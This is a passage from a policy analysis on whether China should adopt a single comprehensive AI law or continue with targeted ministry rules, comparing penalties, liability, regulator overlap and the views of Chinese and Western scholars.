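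Penalties would change far more. If a company seriously violates the April 2026 measures and no other law sets a penalty, it can be fined at most 200,000 yuan, and only if the violation harms someone's life or health. The model law would allow fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, which would be 80 million yuan for a company with revenue of 2 billion. The Personal Information Protection Law already allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue for serious misuse of personal data. The model law would allow fines of similar size for failures that have nothing to do with data, such as poor risk management.

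The model law could also change who has to prove fault in a lawsuit. Suppose the app failed to respond to clear signs of a crisis and a user was hurt. Today the family would normally have to prove that the company was at fault. Under the model law, once the family had shown the harm and a breach of the company's duties, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a judge can already treat a breach of the ministries' rules as evidence of carelessness. It would matter most when the company held the relevant records and the family could not get them.

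The model law has no two-hour reminder and no ban on virtual partners for minors. It contains only general duties to consider minors' needs and avoid harming people's health, and it leaves the details of labelling, safety assessment and ethics review to other national rules. Even if China adopted it unchanged, the company would still need to follow something like the April 2026 measures.

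## Should China pass one AI law or keep issuing targeted rules?

China has a good case for settling some AI questions by statute, mainly penalties, liability and the use of training data, but a much weaker case for putting them all into one law now. Chinese scholars and officials on both sides mostly expect a general law eventually, but disagree about how soon it should come and how much it should contain.

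### The arguments for one law

Supporters of a single law first object that ministries' rules have low legal rank, which Zhou Hui, who led work on the CASS model law, criticized in the 2024 collection by Yang and colleagues. An early draft of the generative AI measures included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Under the final version, violators face a warning or suspension, and heavier punishment only if they have also broken a law, as Teng (2023) reported for the news agency AFP.

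But giving rules a higher legal rank doesn't require a comprehensive law. The legislature can amend an existing statute, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law, and the State Council can issue a regulation. Zhi Zhenfeng, the CASS scholar interviewed by Legal Daily in July 2026, wants to raise the legal rank of the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment at a suitable time, but prefers targeted rules for now.

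A second complaint is that too many agencies supervise the same companies, which Chinese scholars call "nine dragons governing the water". In the same 2024 collection, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, reported that the assessment of a large model partly overlapped with the ethics review of the same technology. Cheng added that companies could not tell how the two were related. Wang Yi (2026), a CASS scholar who wants a dedicated AI law, argues that scattered rules produce both gaps and duplicate supervision.

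A law that names one regulator may not end overlapping supervision. Mingli Shi, writing in the DigiChina forum on the CASS draft, cited the Personal Information Protection Law as an example. It authorizes the CAC to coordinate privacy regulation, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others still supervise parts of the field. Shi thought a new AI office would need its own powers to investigate and punish, and that the law would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Those limits are the hardest part to agree on because the same agencies would help draft the law.

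*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app because the CAC's registry treats each algorithm separately. This duplication has little to do with the number of regulators, and the CAC could probably simplify the process without a new law.

Companies also want to know who pays when an AI product causes harm and what data they may use to train models. Cheng argued that existing rules put most of the responsibility on the company offering a service, which often has little control over the underlying model. A law could divide liability between the model's developer and the companies that build on it, and exempt open-source models.

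Cheng found that Chinese developers trained large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Chinese datasets came mainly from local government portals and major news sites, and copyright kept out better material such as CNKI, a large database of academic papers. Cheng wanted the law to allow training without permission or payment if the use was transformative and did not interfere with the work's normal use or unreasonably harm its owner. Two years later, Zhi still described data as the area with the fewest rules and the one where that shortage held the industry back most.

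Even so, one law might leave much of this unresolved. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, warned in the 2024 collection against expecting a single AI law to solve all the industry's problems. There was no consensus on property rights in data, so Zheng advised leaving them to later legislation. The main legal issue also varies by use: accidents for self-driving cars, personal data for facial recognition, and copyright for generative AI.

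Courts can fill part of the gap. In May 2026 Liu Guixiang, a senior judge, said courts would refine their rules on AI and data property rights over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026). The top court issued guidance on AI disputes in September. An amendment to the Copyright Law would give developers more legal certainty about training data, and it would not have to wait for a general AI law.

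The last argument for a statute is that it would help China shape international rules. Cheng wanted the law to give legal support to China's role in global governance. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), who compared China's options with the EU's AI Act, hoped fair and inclusive rules would strengthen China's voice.

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that the goal of global leadership in AI regulation had much influence on Chinese regulators, and called it a "nice-to-have". China had first regulated recommendation algorithms, a minor subject in the international debate, and its rules on them do not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Some Chinese policy analysts found it harder to go first, because they had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act.

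China has won diplomatic support without an AI law, though a statute might add to its influence. In 2024, more than 140 countries backed its United Nations resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, according to Wang and colleagues.

### The arguments for targeted rules

Ministries can react much faster than the legislature. The CAC and two ministries completed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC decided that those rules did not deal well enough with chatbots, and had the generative AI measures ready by July 2023. A bill that needed three readings could hardly have passed that quickly.

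Targeted rules also let regulators learn as they go. CAC officials reportedly understood little of the technical detail when they first met companies about their algorithm filings, and company representatives had to explain it with metaphors. Later rules also used the registry those officials were building. Sheehan thought this experience would make a national law easier to draft.

But the speed also has drawbacks. Sheehan noted that repeated revisions can confuse companies trying to comply, though regulators accept this as part of governing a fast-changing technology. Angela Zhang describes a worse case in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese authorities cracked down on technology companies far faster than American or European regulators could have, and the erratic policy deterred investment. That campaign was not mainly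 about AI, but it helps explain why a company might prefer rules that change more slowly. However, ministries could still issue quick rules under a general law.

Supporters of targeted rules also argue that the technology changes too fast for a statute. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes this case in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao says a comprehensive law is "by no means the best path" and points to the EU, which proposed loosening its rules on training data in 2025 and is still arguing over how to apply its AI Act to high-risk uses. Yao would rather keep adjusting China's existing rules, including the filing system that nearly 800 models have gone through.

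Some scholars who want a law have tried to address this by proposing one that is easy to update. Zhang Linghan, one of the drafters of the law schools' text, proposed that the regulator regularly revise how it classifies AI systems. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University went further in 2024, arguing that AI's risks had become fairly stable and predictable, even with newer models such as Claude and the video generator Sora. Their argument now looks premature, since agencies have had to write separate rules for AI companions.

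Zhang Linghan's answer is better, but if regulators can keep changing the categories, the law would give companies less of the certainty that was another argument for passing it.

The third argument is about competition with the United States. Cheng, who supported a law, warned that treating all AI alike could slow China's attempt to catch up. Small companies knew little about the existing rules, and giving every company the same duties could favor large ones. In March 2025, MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* linked the legislature's caution to industry calls for growth and to rivalry with the United States.

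Angela Zhang thinks China's leniency is partly strategic. The government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them harshly. American limits on chip exports and China's weak economy have made it even less willing to impose strict rules. She thinks the generative AI measures and local AI laws do little to protect the public and mainly signal support for the industry. In 2023 she told AFP that Chinese legislation was less strict than the EU's but stricter than that of the United States. By 2024 she thought China's approach might give its companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

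She also warned that the strategy could backfire, because regulation that falls too far behind could lead to accidents or even disasters. China's rules are already strict in some respects. Zhang described the security assessment that some generative AI services must pass before launch as a licensing requirement that no other country had. These companies therefore already face a serious burden, which a general law could even reduce if it merged overlapping assessments.

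Wang Jun, a drafter of the CASS model law, said that clear duties can improve the business environment and that consumers' distrust was limiting the industry's growth. Yao opposes a comprehensive law but agrees that clear limits can help companies innovate. Whether a law would hurt Chinese companies therefore depends on its contents, and neither side can show much about its effects without an official draft.

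### What Wang Hongyu has said

The fullest public explanation from inside the legislature supports a gradual approach. Wang Hongyu, of the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office, gave it in a speech on 11 July 2024. Geopolitechs (2024), a blog on Chinese technology policy, summarized the speech from a recording.

Wang said AI carried real risks but warned against exaggerating them. He argued that pursuing too much safety could leave China behind, and that "not developing is the greatest insecurity". He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles, as an example of how a law can hold back an industry.

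He set out several ways to act before passing a general law:

1. Interpret existing law flexibly, for example on whether training a model counts as fair use of copyrighted work.
2. Authorize local governments or the State Council to make rules for particular uses, as China has done for connected cars.
3. Pass "small, fast, and nimble" legislation, or amend existing laws, where a problem is urgent.

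A general AI law would then cover only common and fundamental issues, because different uses need different rules on risk, qualifications and liability. It would have to fit with the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Wang also suggested changing the criminal law to deal with serious abuse of AI.

MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (April 2026) reported that Wang had developed these views in an article for the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex saw new priorities but also continuity with the 2024 speech. It called Wang a division chief in the research office, whereas Geopolitechs had called him the office's director, which would mean the speech came from a more senior official. Geopolitechs also thought such a speech needed the Commission's approval and in effect represented the Commission's position. The Standing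 Committee's annual plans are consistent with Wang's caution but do not adopt his list of steps.

In their academic paper, Wang and colleagues recommend almost the same sequence as Wang Hongyu: flexible interpretation, then local experiments, then small targeted laws while a comprehensive one develops. Their paper adds little independent support for his view, because it cites a news report from the day of his speech for all three steps.

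### What form a law could take

There are at least three options between one detailed code and no law at all. The one with the most official backing is to continue with targeted rules and pass a general law later. Zhi gave three reasons for it in the Legal Daily interviews: small, quick rules have worked in practice; AI's uses differ so much that a law covering all of them could become a list of empty principles; and court cases and local experiments can supply evidence for a better national law.

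Zhi would pass the general law once lawmakers understood how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well the existing rules work. These conditions are sensible but have no clear threshold, so a supporter of the law could argue that China already meets them, while an opponent could still argue in five years that it doesn't.

Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University's law school, proposed a different kind of law in the same interviews, one that concentrates on a top-level framework. The framework would guide or require everyone in the AI industry to pay attention to important social values and rights, and it would settle who decides each question and by what procedure. The law would also set minimum safety requirements, leave companies some room for trial and error, and include protections to keep the public's trust.

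Dai's second part could help with overlapping regulators, provided the law took powers from some of them. Many liability and copyright questions would still need other laws. Cheng and Zheng also expected a general law with broad provisions. Cheng would leave detailed rules on self-driving cars and medical AI to legislation for those industries, and Zheng would add clauses that let more specific laws take precedence.

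Zhi was mainly discussing when to pass a general law and Dai what legislation should contain, so their views do not contradict each other. But the English excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) run their answers together without attribution, so readers may mistake them for one proposal.

The third option is a law mainly to promote AI. Zhao and Zhou argued that its first aim should be to encourage innovation and that scholars had concentrated too much on risk. Cheng listed possible measures, including public funding, tax relief, easier access to data and lighter duties for small companies. Such a law would probably meet less resistance from industry, but Cheng thought it should also set out companies' duties and regulators' powers. Since the Cybersecurity Law already contains general promises of support, a promotion law would add most if it changed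 specific rules, such as those on copyright.

### Sheehan's forecast and the Yale fellows

In July 2023, Sheehan expected the targeted rules to lead to a "capstone" law that would build on them and cover AI more generally. He based this on China's internet regulation, where ministries issued narrow rules for years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. He said there was no firm deadline but that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by 6 to 18 months of revision. Even the slowest version of that timetable would have produced a finished law by about mid-2026.

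The prediction got the timing wrong, but the order it described, with targeted rules first and a comprehensive law later, could still prove right. China has kept adding targeted rules, and the State Council now speaks of comprehensive legislation. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that the law was delayed partly because Chinese leaders loosened restrictions on technology from 2022 to early 2025 to help the economy grow. A slower pace would also match China's regulation of the internet, where narrow rules accumulated for more than a decade before a broader law. Geopolitechs came closer on timing in July 2024, when its author expected no AI law for at least two to three years.

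Fellows of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center have mostly commented on particular rules and cases, not on whether China should pass one law. Jeremy Daum discussed the draft generative AI rules in The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), a podcast about whether they would stifle innovation. After the final version came out, he told AFP that the draft was partly meant to keep censors' strict control over online content. In an event series at Yale Center Beijing, Karman Lucero has used real disputes to compare how American and Chinese law deal with copyright, personal data, deepfakes and misinformation. These individual contributions do not put the center on either side of the debate.
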